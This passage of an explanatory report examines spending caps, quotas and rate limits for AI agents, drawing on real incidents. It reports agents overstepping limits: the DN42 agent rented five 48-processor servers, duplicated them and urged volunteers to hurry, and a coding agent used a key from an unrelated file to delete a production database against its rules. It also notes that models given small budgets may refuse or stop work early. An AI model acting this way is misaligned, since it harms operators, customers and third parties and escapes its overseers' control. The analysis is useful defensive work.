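By default, Khan's software reserves four to six times what calls cost. Across 5,190 calls, the mean reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost and the median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls account for much of the excess. In Khan's example, a firm that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents each spends $500 a day but has to set aside $3,000, which matters if it pays the provider in advance.

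Even a firm that pays afterwards loses some work to refused calls. Khan added the software to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, and gave it 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. It completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. Khan estimates that all 40 would have cost 7.3 cents without a cap.

Better estimates reduce the waste. A version that adjusts its estimates from earlier calls lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly before each call brought it close to the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, or about one and a half to three minutes over 100 calls.

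Settlement also relies on the provider's report of what each call used, and Khan cites four fault reports where that information was missing or wrong. Khan also simulated a provider that underreported usage. When it reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap, and the average overrun across all sessions was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138%. Checking the records against the real bill after every three calls cut that average to 23%. An operator who can't get billing data that quickly could skip the refunds and treat each reservation as spent. This protects the cap from underreported usage but uses up the budget several times faster.

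Reasoning models are harder to budget for because, before answering, they write out intermediate reasoning that the user often can't see but still pays for. Khan puts this hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. At the upper end, a 300-token answer comes with 15,000 hidden tokens, which would cost 15 cents at GPT-4o's output price. Software that reserved enough for a 1,000-token answer would have set aside only 1 cent for output. Khan therefore excludes reasoning models from the guarantee and recommends relying first on the provider's own limits on reasoning.

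The size of this gap depends on what the provider's output limit covers. In OpenAI's current interface, the limit covers reasoning and the answer together, according to *fix(codex-executor): handle response.incomplete + raise output-token budget* (sfreudenthaler, 2026). Anthropic also describes its per-request limit as a cap on generated tokens. With a limit like that, the software can reserve enough for the worst case, and the guarantee should hold.

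When a model's reasoning and its answer share one token limit, the model may use up the limit before it has written an answer. The developers of dotCMS, a content management system, use an OpenAI model to review code changes automatically. About 43% of recent reviews had failed without producing any output, and sfreudenthaler, who works on the project, traced this to the shared limit. The limit held down the cost of each review, but the project still paid for the reasoning in the failed ones.

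### Whether a model can predict what it will need

A reservation covers only the next call. It can't show whether the rest of the task will fit in the budget, so an agent may spend $9 of a $10 budget on a task it had no chance of finishing. If the model could predict early on that the task wouldn't fit, its operator could stop it and keep most of the money.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models make such predictions. They recorded agents working on tasks without enforcing a budget, then replayed each recording up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could see how much the agent had used so far but nothing later, and it could give a range or answer "impossible". The researchers then compared its answer with the rest of the recording.

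The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They worked in four environments:

| Environment | Budget | Tasks completed | Ranges containing the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 2,500 tokens | 7–56% | 9–46% |
| Search-R1, questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens | 35–76% | 0–37% |
| SWE-bench, repairs to real software | 160 turns | 33–72% | 7–44% |
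| Warehouse, running a supply chain for 24 weeks | Money, time and storage space | Not applicable | 17–50% |

The figures run from the worst model to the best. The last column counts only cases where the task was achievable, and even then no model's ranges contained the true value more than about half the time. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at predicting their needs. On Search-R1, Opus answered the most questions, but Sonnet gave better ranges.

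Every model's wrong estimates were more often too low than too high in every environment. On attempts that eventually failed, the models still classified the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the attempt. On Search-R1, three of the five models never correctly flagged a failing attempt. In the Warehouse environment, assuming that spending would continue at its average rate so far often predicted the use of money about as well as asking the model.

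Even so, the warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping the agent the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most but gave the most false alarms, wrongly answering "impossible" in 6.6% of its checks on attempts that went on to succeed. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask the question at every turn, so the net gain would be smaller. Savings were close to zero on Search-R1, where most attempts ended within a few turns anyway.

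Stopping early lowers an agent's average spending, but it doesn't limit how much the agent can spend. GPT-5.2 never flagged 91 of its 215 failed attempts, and Opus never flagged 107 of 169. Without a separate cap, the agents could have kept spending on those attempts. The stuck model also makes the estimate, so if it wrongly predicts that the next retry will work, it will probably also predict that it is nearly done. A prompt injection from a web page could also distort the estimate.

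Training can improve the estimates. After Lin and colleagues trained a small model on Sokoban, its accuracy at judging whether a puzzle was still solvable rose from about 26% to 90%. Its estimated ranges also improved, but contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Models trained on one kind of task also kept little of the improvement on others, which is a problem for an agent that does many kinds of work.

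Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that relies on the model to pace itself. The model receives a running countdown of its remaining tokens and uses it to prioritize work and decide when to finish. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and tells developers who need a firm limit to also set the per-request cap on output. That cap applies separately to each request, so a firm limit on the whole task also requires a cap on the number of turns or the total cost.

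The countdown also doesn't match the number of tokens billed. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent uses 19,000 tokens of its budget over three turns. But the software resends the conversation with each request, so the three requests contain about 20,800 input tokens, and the model writes another 15,000. The provider processes nearly 36,000 tokens, though it may charge less for the repeated ones. An operator who multiplied the countdown by the price per token would underestimate the cost of a long task.

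### When the budget runs out mid-task

Even a hard limit that works perfectly can cause harm by stopping the agent at a bad moment. Say the bicycle shop's agent has to cancel and refund 40 orders for a recalled brake. It cancels all 40 first, then runs out of its token budget after 12 refunds. The other 28 customers have neither a brake nor their money. The shop saved perhaps a dollar on tokens, and it may not notice the missing refunds until customers complain. If the owner renews the budget and the agent starts again with no record of its progress, it may also refund the first 12 customers twice.

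Stopping an agent does less damage if it hasn't changed anything yet. In Anthropic's example of an agent repairing failing tests, a limit of two turns would stop it after it had read the files but before it edited them. The operator would have paid for nothing, but the code would be unchanged. The failed reviews at dotCMS were also fairly benign, because the system posted a failure notice instead of reporting that the code was clean.

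One remedy is to warn the agent before the budget runs out. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, which documents open-source software for coordinating agents, describes a default mode that gives the agent one last turn to save its work and write a summary when 20% or less of the budget remains. This suits a coding task, where a person can continue from the summary. It would not help much with 28 outstanding refunds, which could take many more turns.

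Developers can also arrange the work so that running out of budget can't leave a task half finished. The shop could give its agent a single tool that cancels an order, refunds it and records that it has done both. The token budget might still run out after 12 orders, but those 12 would be complete and the other 28 untouched. If one tool can't cover all the steps, a developer can pair each step with another that reverses it, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem called a saga in 1987. If the agent has to carry out the reversals itself, they use tokens too, so the operator has to reserve some of the budget for them. With a $10 cap, for example, the agent could stop taking on new work at $8 and keep $2 for finishing or undoing what it had started.

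Anthropic's soft budget deals with the same problem by letting the model overrun when stopping would be more disruptive than finishing. This is reasonable as long as there is also a higher, hard cap, since otherwise the size of the overrun depends on the model's behavior.

A budget that is too small can also change how the agent behaves from the start. Anthropic warns that a model given 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours may refuse it, do only a small part of it or stop early. The company advises developers to measure what their tasks normally use and, if the model starts refusing work, to raise the budget before changing anything else. dotCMS also raised its limit after its reviews failed. Raising the limit is often the right fix, but it creates the same pressure that led brokers to set their order limits too high. Each increase raises the amount a runaway agent can spend.

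A token budget also treats actions of the same length alike, whatever they do. tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* (2026) proposes considering whether the next step can be undone. Under this proposal, an agent that has used 99% of its tokens could still run a search in an isolated test environment, while one at 80% could not send an email to an outsider, however few tokens it took. The distinction is useful, but tying it to the token budget gives odd results. An email is just as irreversible when the agent has used 10% of its tokens, and at 80% the email may be telling a customer that their refund is on its way.

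## Cloud budgets that reported the spending a day late

A token budget counts only what the model reads and writes. An agent with access to a cloud account can also rent servers, which are billed separately. The operator can set a budget for those charges too, but cloud companies often take hours to calculate what a customer owes. In May 2026 an agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in about a day, and its operator found out from charges on a credit card.

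### Five large servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a private network on which volunteers practise running the kind of systems that connect the internet, mostly on small rented servers. On 9 May an agent working for a user called JertLinc asked the volunteers to register it so it could index the network. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, the network engineer Lan Tian (2026) published the agent's messages and the volunteers' chat logs. JertLinc had given the agent full access to an AWS account, with a key that would expire the following week.

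The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its operator for permission. The operator agreed, and the agent submitted a registration request with a plan to scan the network every hour at a combined 100 gigabits a second. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that for this the agent set up five servers with 48 processors each, load balancers to spread traffic among them, and small programs that AWS runs on demand. Members of the community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

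The agent described all this in a CloudFormation template, a file that lists a set of resources for AWS to create together, and then applied the template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole set. The operator later blamed the bill on this duplication, and the prices support that explanation. Each of these servers costs a little over $2 an hour at AWS's usual US rates, so the original five would have cost about $260 a day, or 4% of the bill.

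The job was also too large to finish. The address range that the agent proposed to scan contains about 10^36 addresses. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), one volunteer estimated that scanning even a single ordinary subnet of it would take on the order of a thousand years. The agent kept the servers on and urged the volunteers to hurry because the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

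Some volunteers then tried to make the agent waste as much money as possible. They asked it to calculate scanning times and sent it to a website that generates nonsense for language models to read.

The operator stopped the agent after about 24 hours and asked the volunteers to donate money to cover the bill, but they refused. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The key's expiry alone would not have ended the spending, because an expired key prevents new requests but does not switch off servers that are already running.

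These figures come from the operator's own messages. Logan Kelly of Waxell, a company that sells controls on agents' actions, also notes that the public record does not show whether the operator had set any budget or alert. The incident therefore shows how fast an agent can spend when nothing stops it. The argument against relying on cloud budgets is that they take too long to update.

### A $100 budget against $272 an hour

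The agent's spending averaged about $272 an hour, so it would have used up a $100 budget in 22 minutes. AWS Budgets updates its information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, using billing data that AWS refreshes at least once a day. AWS warns customers that they may pass a threshold before it notifies them, because turning a record of use into a charge takes time.

Some systems are faster. In *How Often Is a Budget Updated?*, Huawei Cloud promises hourly updates. The software company Jamf built its own check on what its engineers spend on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to language models. According to *Tokenomics at scale*, the check runs every 15 minutes and multiplies the token counts in Jamf's usage logs by the published prices, so Jamf doesn't have to wait for the bill.

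Using the formula from the first section, a $100 budget on an account spending $272 an hour would give these results:

| Metering delay | Comparable system | Worst spending |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Jamf's check | $168 |
| 1 hour | Huawei Cloud's budgets | $372 |
| 8 hours | AWS Budgets, shorter interval | $2,277 |
| 12 hours | AWS Budgets, longer interval | $3,366 |
| 24 hours | Day-old billing data | $6,631 |

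With day-old data, the budget would have made almost no difference on DN42, because the operator stopped the agent after about a day anyway.

The table assumes that the check stops the spending immediately, which an alert would not do. The average rate of $272 an hour may also be too low for the later hours, since each copy of the template added more servers.

### What the scan could have done to the volunteers

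No budget on the AWS account would have measured the risk to DN42's volunteers. Many of their servers have connections of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit a second, so the proposed scan had 100 to 1,000 times the capacity of any one of them. Even a small part of that traffic, sent to one server, could have knocked it off the network, and the agent planned to repeat the scan every hour.

This harm would have been cheap to cause. AWS usually charges about 9 cents per gigabyte for outgoing data in its US regions. Filling a connection of 100 megabits a second for an hour takes 45 gigabytes, which would cost the operator about $4. An agent with a $100 budget could therefore keep one volunteer offline for a whole day, even if the meter reported spending without delay.

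DN42 already had customs that addressed the risk directly. According to Lan Tian's account, people who scan the network usually announce it on the mailing list, let others opt out and send requests at a reasonable rate. After stopping the agent, the operator promised a new one with a restricted AWS key and a limit of 100 megabits a second. These restrictions would have been a great improvement for the network as a whole, but an agent that sent all its traffic to one server could still have filled the slower connections.

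The volunteers were protected because the agent needed their approval to join. They had not accepted its registration when the operator shut the agent down, so it apparently never had a connection it could use to scan them. They later adopted a rule that only real people may take part.

### Two bills run up by attackers

Attackers have also run up large cloud bills without an AI agent making a mistake. This matters to anyone who gives an agent cloud access, because someone who hijacks the agent or steals its credentials can spend through the agent's account.

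InfoQ also describes the case of a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models on Bedrock, and AWS charged the agency $14,000 in a single day. At that rate, the attackers would have used up a $100 budget in about ten minutes.

The agency had experimented with a chatbot meant to use Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line of models, and expected it to cost less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting that required customers to switch on each model, so the thieves could use far more expensive models. If the keys had allowed only Haiku, AWS would have refused requests for other models immediately, although the thieves could still have made many Haiku requests.

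In the second case, Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had set a budget of 10 Australian dollars (about US$7) on a Google Cloud account. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that he woke up to a bill of A$25,672.86 (about US$18,400). An attacker had made more than 60,000 requests, at an average of about 31 US cents each.

Davies says nobody stole the key. Months earlier, Davies had published a small web service that called Google's Gemini models, and the key was stored inside it. The attacker found the service's public address and sent requests to it, and Google's software added the key to each one. Hiding the key gave no protection because the attacker only needed to reach the service that held it. An agent with a paid tool creates the same opening for anyone who can send it messages.

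The A$10 budget only triggered an alert. By the time Davies saw it in the morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to the card, and another A$15,000 followed while Davies was talking to customer support. The card had run out of funds by then, but the bill kept growing because Google bills for usage afterwards. Google has apparently since waived the charge.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The term covers applications that let people make excessive, uncontrolled requests. In one version, "denial of wallet", an attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing to run up the victim's bill. The attacks on Davies and the agency caused this kind of loss, though the attackers may simply have wanted free use of the models.

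### Caps that rise with the spending

Davies's account did have a hard cap, which Google had set. Google sorts customers of its Gemini models into tiers, each with its own maximum spending. Davies's account was in Tier 2, with a limit of $2,000. According to Tom's Hardware, the cap failed as follows:

1. The attacker's requests pushed the account's spending past $1,000.
2. Google's system treated this as grounds for a higher tier and upgraded the account automatically, without notifying Davies.
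3. The new tier's cap was between $20,000 and $100,000, so the requests continued past the old limit.

The upgrade presumably helps growing businesses, which would otherwise reach their limit just as they became popular. But a flood of fraudulent requests looks much like sudden popularity if the system checks only the amount spent. The tier cap failed to limit the loss when Davies needed it, because a cap that rises with spending does not bound the loss.

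AWS's coding tool Kiro has a safer arrangement, in which administrators set their own cap on extra spending and AWS limits how high they can set it. Kiro's *Set a cap on overage spend, or pre-pay for it* explains that this maximum adjusts automatically with the account's usage history. A higher maximum lets administrators raise their cap further but doesn't change the cap they have chosen.

AWS Budgets also lets a customer schedule increases, for example by 5% a month. At that rate, a $100 budget reaches about $180 after a year, whether or not anyone still thinks the agent needs the money.

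Automatic top-ups can undo a cap in a similar way. If the bicycle shop buys $50 of credit in advance and its agent can't buy more, the agent can spend at most $50, provided the seller refuses requests once the credit is gone. Kiro sells such credit packs to individual developers, starting at $5. But many services that sell prepaid credit also offer to add more automatically when the balance runs low. Suppose the shop tells the seller to add $50 whenever the balance falls below $10. An agent stuck in a loop at $20 an hour would trigger nine top-ups in the first day and spend $480. To limit the total, the shop needs to set a monthly maximum on top-ups or turn them off.

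### What the main providers' limits do now

Several providers have introduced hard limits since the DN42 incident. They cover different things:

| Limit | What it covers | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets | An account's costs, or a chosen part of them | Sends an alert and can also restrict permissions or stop chosen servers |
| AWS spend limit | One project | AWS pauses the project for the rest of the month |
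| Google Cloud spend cap | Certain services within a project | Google pauses new use of the service |
| OpenAI hard limit | One project | Requests to the models fail |
| Anthropic spend limits | A whole organization or one workspace | Requests to the models fail |

AWS's *Configuring budget actions* explains that, besides sending an alert, a budget can withdraw the permission to create new servers or stop particular servers, either automatically or after a person approves. Neither action would fully stop an agent like the one on DN42. Withdrawing the permission leaves existing servers running, and an operator can't choose in advance to stop servers that the agent has not created yet. If a budget stops a server in an auto-scaling group, which keeps a set number of servers running, AWS starts a replacement unless a second budget action removes the group's permission to do so.

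AWS can also warn customers when it forecasts that they will exceed a budget, but it needs about five weeks of past usage to make the forecast. A new account set up for an agent would not get these warnings at first.

AWS announced a newer spend limit, which is a hard limit, on 16 September 2026 but has so far released it to a limited number of customers, according to Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*. AWS sends notices at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit. It applies the limit before tax, so at a tax rate of 20% a $100 limit allows a bill of $120. Customers can also have AWS block new resources about seven days before they would reach the limit. This suits a bill that grows gradually, but an agent that spends $272 an hour reaches a $100 limit in about 22 minutes, too quickly for a seven-day forecast to help.

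AWS has a separate alert for unusual spending, called Cost Anomaly Detection. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) reports that a customer who used it still ran up $30,141.33 on Bedrock in April 2026 while trying Claude Opus. AWS (2026) did not announce until August that the tool would automatically check spending on other companies' models on Bedrock, which include Claude. That gap may well explain why the tool didn't help in April. *AWS re:Invent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AWS announced spending caps for Bedrock on 1 December.

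Google Cloud introduced its spend caps in July 2026 and made them generally available in November. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) lists the four services they cover: the Gemini API, Google's Agent Platform, and two services that run customers' programs, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. The caps don't cover ordinary rented servers, so if an agent did on Google Cloud what the DN42 agent did on AWS, most of its spending would fall outside the cap.

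On OpenAI's platform, the operator has to switch on the hard spending limit separately from any spend alert. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that requests fail once the project's tracked spending reaches the limit.

Anthropic lets customers divide their organization into workspaces and give each one a spending limit below the organization's. A workspace without its own limit can spend up to the organization's limit, so an operator who wants to cap an agent at $100 a month needs to give it a workspace and set the limit there. Neither company's limit covers servers that an agent rents elsewhere.

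The agent must also be unable to raise the limit. On AWS, a program with the right permission can change a budget with a single request, and an agent with full access to an account would normally have that permission. According to AWS's *UpdateBudget*, a budget's calculated spending drops to zero after any change, until new usage data arrives. An operator who lowers a budget during an incident may therefore make the recorded spending less accurate for a while. Anthropic's customers mostly set limits on its website, because setting them through the API is still in early access. An agent with only a key for calling the models has no obvious way to raise its own limit.

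### Why providers hesitate to cut customers off

Providers have reason to be cautious, because a cut-off can do more damage than a large bill. Suppose the bicycle shop's website runs on the same cloud project as its agent. If the agent uses up the project's budget on a Saturday morning, the provider may shut down the website too, and the shop would lose a weekend's sales to save a few hundred dollars. Kelly makes the same objection to limits on a shared key or account, since they can stop every other program that uses it.

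Suspending an account can do much more harm when the customer is large. The newsletter Last Week in AWS reports that Google suspended Railway's account without calling first, even though Railway spent eight figures a year on Google Cloud. Railway hosts other companies' software, so a suspension can affect people who have never dealt with Google.

AI also makes it harder to tell a fault from legitimate heavy use. *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) cites Google's observation that a short prompt can set off a long chain of work. A provider that cut off every sudden increase in usage would interrupt some tasks that the customer was willing to pay for.

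Stored data is also a difficulty, because a provider can stop charging for it only by deleting it or keeping it for free. Google leaves the data in place and continues to charge for it.

Willison argues that hard caps should be the default and that customers should have to opt out explicitly, though he accepts that some businesses would rather pay than go offline. This seems right for small accounts. The agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month would have lost little if AWS had cut off its experimental chatbot at $100. A hospital or a hosting company has more to lose from an outage and usually has staff who can decide whether to remove the cap. An operator can get much of the same benefit today by giving each agent its own project or account, so that a cut-off stops only that agent.

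Some of the delay is avoidable. Providers can check the cost before they begin the work if they know the price in advance. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes such a check for its quantum computers. The customer pays a set price for each task and each repetition, so AWS can calculate the cost beforehand and reject a task that would exceed the remaining budget. Khan uses this reservation method for model calls. The cost of a rented server is harder to check in advance because nobody knows when the customer will switch it off.

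### Forbidding the large server

A limit on quantity avoids the billing delay. When an agent asks AWS for a server, AWS can check the type of server and the number already running before it grants the request, without knowing what anything costs. If the request breaks a rule, AWS refuses it, so no server starts and no charge arises. A budget can take effect only after the server has started, AWS has recorded its use and the billing system has priced that use.

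Operators can set two kinds of rule. The first is a service control policy, which a company applies to an entire AWS account and users of that account can't override. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described the $14,000 theft, recommends using one to block expensive types of server. Such a policy would have blocked the DN42 agent's first large server. But on its own it works like a per-action cap, so the agent could still start many small servers.

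The second is a quota, which limits how much of something an account may use at once. AWS measures its main quotas for rented servers in processors. The DN42 agent's five servers had 240 processors between them, and the quota would have had these effects:

- With a quota of 240, AWS would have started the first five servers and refused every duplicate. The servers would have cost about $260 a day.
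- With a quota of 16, AWS would have refused even the first one, since it had 48 processors. The agent could still have run smaller servers of the same type, at a total of about $17 a day.

A quota makes a slow budget useful again because it sets the maximum spending rate, which the operator needs to calculate the overshoot. If an agent can spend at most $17 a day on servers, a $100 budget with a day's delay can let through about $117 of spending, compared with $6,631 at the DN42 rate. The operator has to repeat the calculation for everything else the agent can buy, because a quota on processors doesn't limit load balancers, calls to language models or outgoing data. A processor quota would also have done little for the volunteers, since even a small server can send 100 megabits a second.

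Quotas also suit services that aren't sold by the server. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports per-user resource limits* (2026) describes per-user limits on storage and on the hours that agents work. When a user reaches a limit, AWS blocks further use but keeps the existing content.

An operator who can't forbid an action can still be alerted to it sooner than to its cost. AWS's activity log records a server launch within minutes, while the charge can take a day to appear. If someone had received an alert ten minutes after the DN42 agent began and stopped it at once, the agent would have spent about $45 at its average rate.

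Quotas have their own weakness because customers often need to raise them. AWS lets a program request an increase, so an agent with full access to the account could ask for one when it ran out of processors. DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026) describes an agent that makes such requests, but each one needs a person's approval and cannot exceed a fixed maximum. An operator whose agent has no reason to change quotas can withhold permission to do so, along with permission to edit budgets.

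## Rate limits: 15,000 calls in an hour and one call that deleted a database

A rate limit, like a quota, takes effect before a bill arrives. In 2026, Google Cloud and its security consultancy, Mandiant, reported a case in which an agent made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. In April of that year, another company's agent deleted a production database with a single call. A rate limit could have prevented most of the cost in the first case, but not the deletion in the second.

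### An accounting agent that kept retrying

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) draws on fieldwork by Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence group. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, summarizes the report's accounting case, which involved no attacker. An unnamed global financial-services company had deployed an agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent found a corrupted null value (a null normally marks a field as empty), and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record, making more paid calls each time, and ran up about $50,000 in charges.

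The calls cost about $3.33 each on average. If the loop lasted a full hour, the agent made 250 calls a minute. At the same price per call, a rate limit would have had these effects:

| Rate limit | Calls in an hour | Cost of the hour | Time to reach $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual) | 15,000 | $50,000 | 1 hour |
| 60 a minute | 3,600 | $12,000 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 10 a minute | 600 | $2,000 | 25 hours |
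| 1 a minute | 60 | $200 | More than 10 days |

A limit of 10 calls a minute would have allowed 600 calls in the hour and cut the bill by 96%, assuming every call cost the same. If calls became more expensive as the loop went on, the first 600 would have cost less than $2,000.

The company also needed a cumulative cap because a rate limit only delays reaching $50,000, as the last column shows. A $500 cap on the task would have allowed 150 calls and, at the agent's actual pace, stopped the loop after 36 seconds, provided the software counted each call before sending it.

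Churchill recommends both kinds of limit, and imagines the loop ending when the agent's 200th call hits the rate limit. The loop would end there only if the software stopped the task. Most services return an error when a customer exceeds a rate limit, and many programs respond by waiting and trying again. The operator has to decide how many refusals or failed attempts to allow before the software ends the task and hands the problem to a person.

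A tight limit also slows legitimate work. If the ledger had 5,000 records to check and each needed one call, a limit of 10 calls a minute would make the job take more than eight hours.

The agent, which had direct read and write access to the company's billing databases, also disrupted live business transactions. The $50,000 does not include any losses this caused the company and its customers. A rate limit on paid calls would have reduced this harm only if it also slowed the agent's changes to the databases. Even then, 600 wrong changes in an hour could delay many payments. Churchill suggests letting such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would then apply.

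### One request to Railway

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with the hosting company Railway. The fullest account of the deletion comes from PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, events ran as follows:

1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
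2. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, but the key also allowed its holder to delete volumes.
4. The agent sent Railway one deletion request. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

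The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer clients were missing from the restored database, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

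Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time PocketOS had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again from the old backup, with large gaps. Railway later recovered the missing data, according to an update from Crane dated 27 April and quoted by Tom's Hardware.

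The deletion took a single request that cost almost nothing, so neither a rate limit above zero nor a spending cap would have prevented it.

Crane complained that Railway had neither a rate limit nor a "cooldown" on destructive operations. A wait between deletions would not delay the first one. A limit of one deletion a day would help a company with 50 volumes by holding the first day's loss to a single volume, but that volume could still be the production database.

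Deletions make up a large share of the known harm from agents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, covers 137 incidents in which agents caused real damage. Its chart attributes 69 to deletion and 10 to financial harm, while its text gives 65 and 19. On either count, deletions outnumber financial losses by more than three to one. This ratio is only a rough guide, because people may be more willing to report a lost database than a large bill, and some of the deletions probably took many calls.

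### Where PocketOS and Railway disagree

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's reply by Abdelwahab, confirms the main events. The agent found a key on the user's machine and called an old part of Railway's system that deleted volumes immediately, whereas users who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The two accounts differ on the backups and the keys.

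Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and quoted Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and the deletion only made backups look unavailable on the website. The recovery suggests that a usable copy survived, but PocketOS had to operate for more than 30 hours as if none had, because it couldn't plan around a backup it didn't know about. A more precise description, from a draft accident report published by mhsu2112, is that the backups customers could see became inaccessible along with the volume.

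Crane claimed that every Railway key had full power over everything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already restrict a key to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but PocketOS had used a key with access to its whole account. Railway accepted some of the blame, because its website didn't make the choice clear and the easiest way to create a key gave it too much access.

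Both sides have a point. A key restricted to staging should have failed on a production volume. But such restrictions limit which projects a key can reach, and Crane wanted to limit what it could do within them. If PocketOS needed to change the web domains of its production system, a key restricted to that system might still have let the agent delete its database. Railway offers finer permissions, but designed them for outside applications that a user has authorized.

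Crane also asked the agent to explain itself. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule against destructive commands that it had broken. It wrote this explanation after the deletion, so the explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The rule was apparently real, since Crane found that it matched Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. But it was an instruction to the model, and nothing in Railway's system enforced it.

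### What API rate limits are for and how providers count them

Providers of an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, limit the rate of requests mainly to protect their capacity and share it fairly. If a service can handle 10,000 requests a minute and one customer's faulty program sends 9,000, everyone else must share the remaining 1,000. A limit of 500 a minute per customer prevents this. The provider bases the limit on what its machines can handle, which may be far more than a customer can afford. The accounting agent made about four calls a second, which a large provider might not have noticed.

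The effect of a limit also depends on whose requests the provider adds together:

- **Per key:** Each key has its own allowance. With five keys at 10 calls a minute each, the accounting agent could have made 50 calls a minute and spent $10,000 in an hour. An agent that can create keys can raise its own limit.
- **Per account:** All the keys share one allowance, so extra keys add nothing. However, one stuck agent can use up the allowance and block the operator's other programs.
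- **Per internet address:** Agents on five servers with separate addresses get five allowances, while fifty employees behind one office connection have to share one.

Sub-agents multiply a rate limit as extra keys do. Four rounds of delegation can produce 121 agents. If each were allowed 10 calls a minute, together they could make 1,210, which would cost about $4,000 a minute at $3.33 a call. As with a shared budget, the operator needs one counter for the whole group.

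Providers may count requests, tokens or both. A limit on requests alone would not stop huge prompts like the ones in the Mastra project, and it can undercount actions, because a single request may contain several. The PocketOS agent used GraphQL, a query language that generally lets a program put several operations in one message. Unless the provider counts operations separately, a message that deletes ten volumes counts the same toward the request limit as a message that deletes one.

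An operator can also set its own limits at a gateway between the agent and the model provider. Kelly notes that one such gateway, Helicone, still listed token limits and the ability to apply several limits to the same request as future features. Such a gateway also counts only calls to models. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request straight to Railway, so a gateway would not have counted it.

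### What does bound a single call

The most direct remedy is a narrower credential. If PocketOS's key had permitted only changes to web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion. Keeping the key out of any file the agent could read would also have helped.

Railway recommends its own connector for AI tools, which uses short-lived keys that aren't stored in a file and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab argues that because the connector offers only a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use, and the PocketOS agent could have found the old key in the file even with the connector installed.

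After the incident, Railway extended its website's 48-hour deletion delay to API deletions and to backups. The system now marks a volume for deletion but keeps the data until the delay ends, so the customer can restore it. Customers may still have an outage until someone notices and undoes the deletion. The delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume, so it would not protect against an agent that logs in to the database and erases every booking. And if the agent's key could cancel the delay, the data would be protected only as long as the agent did not cancel it.

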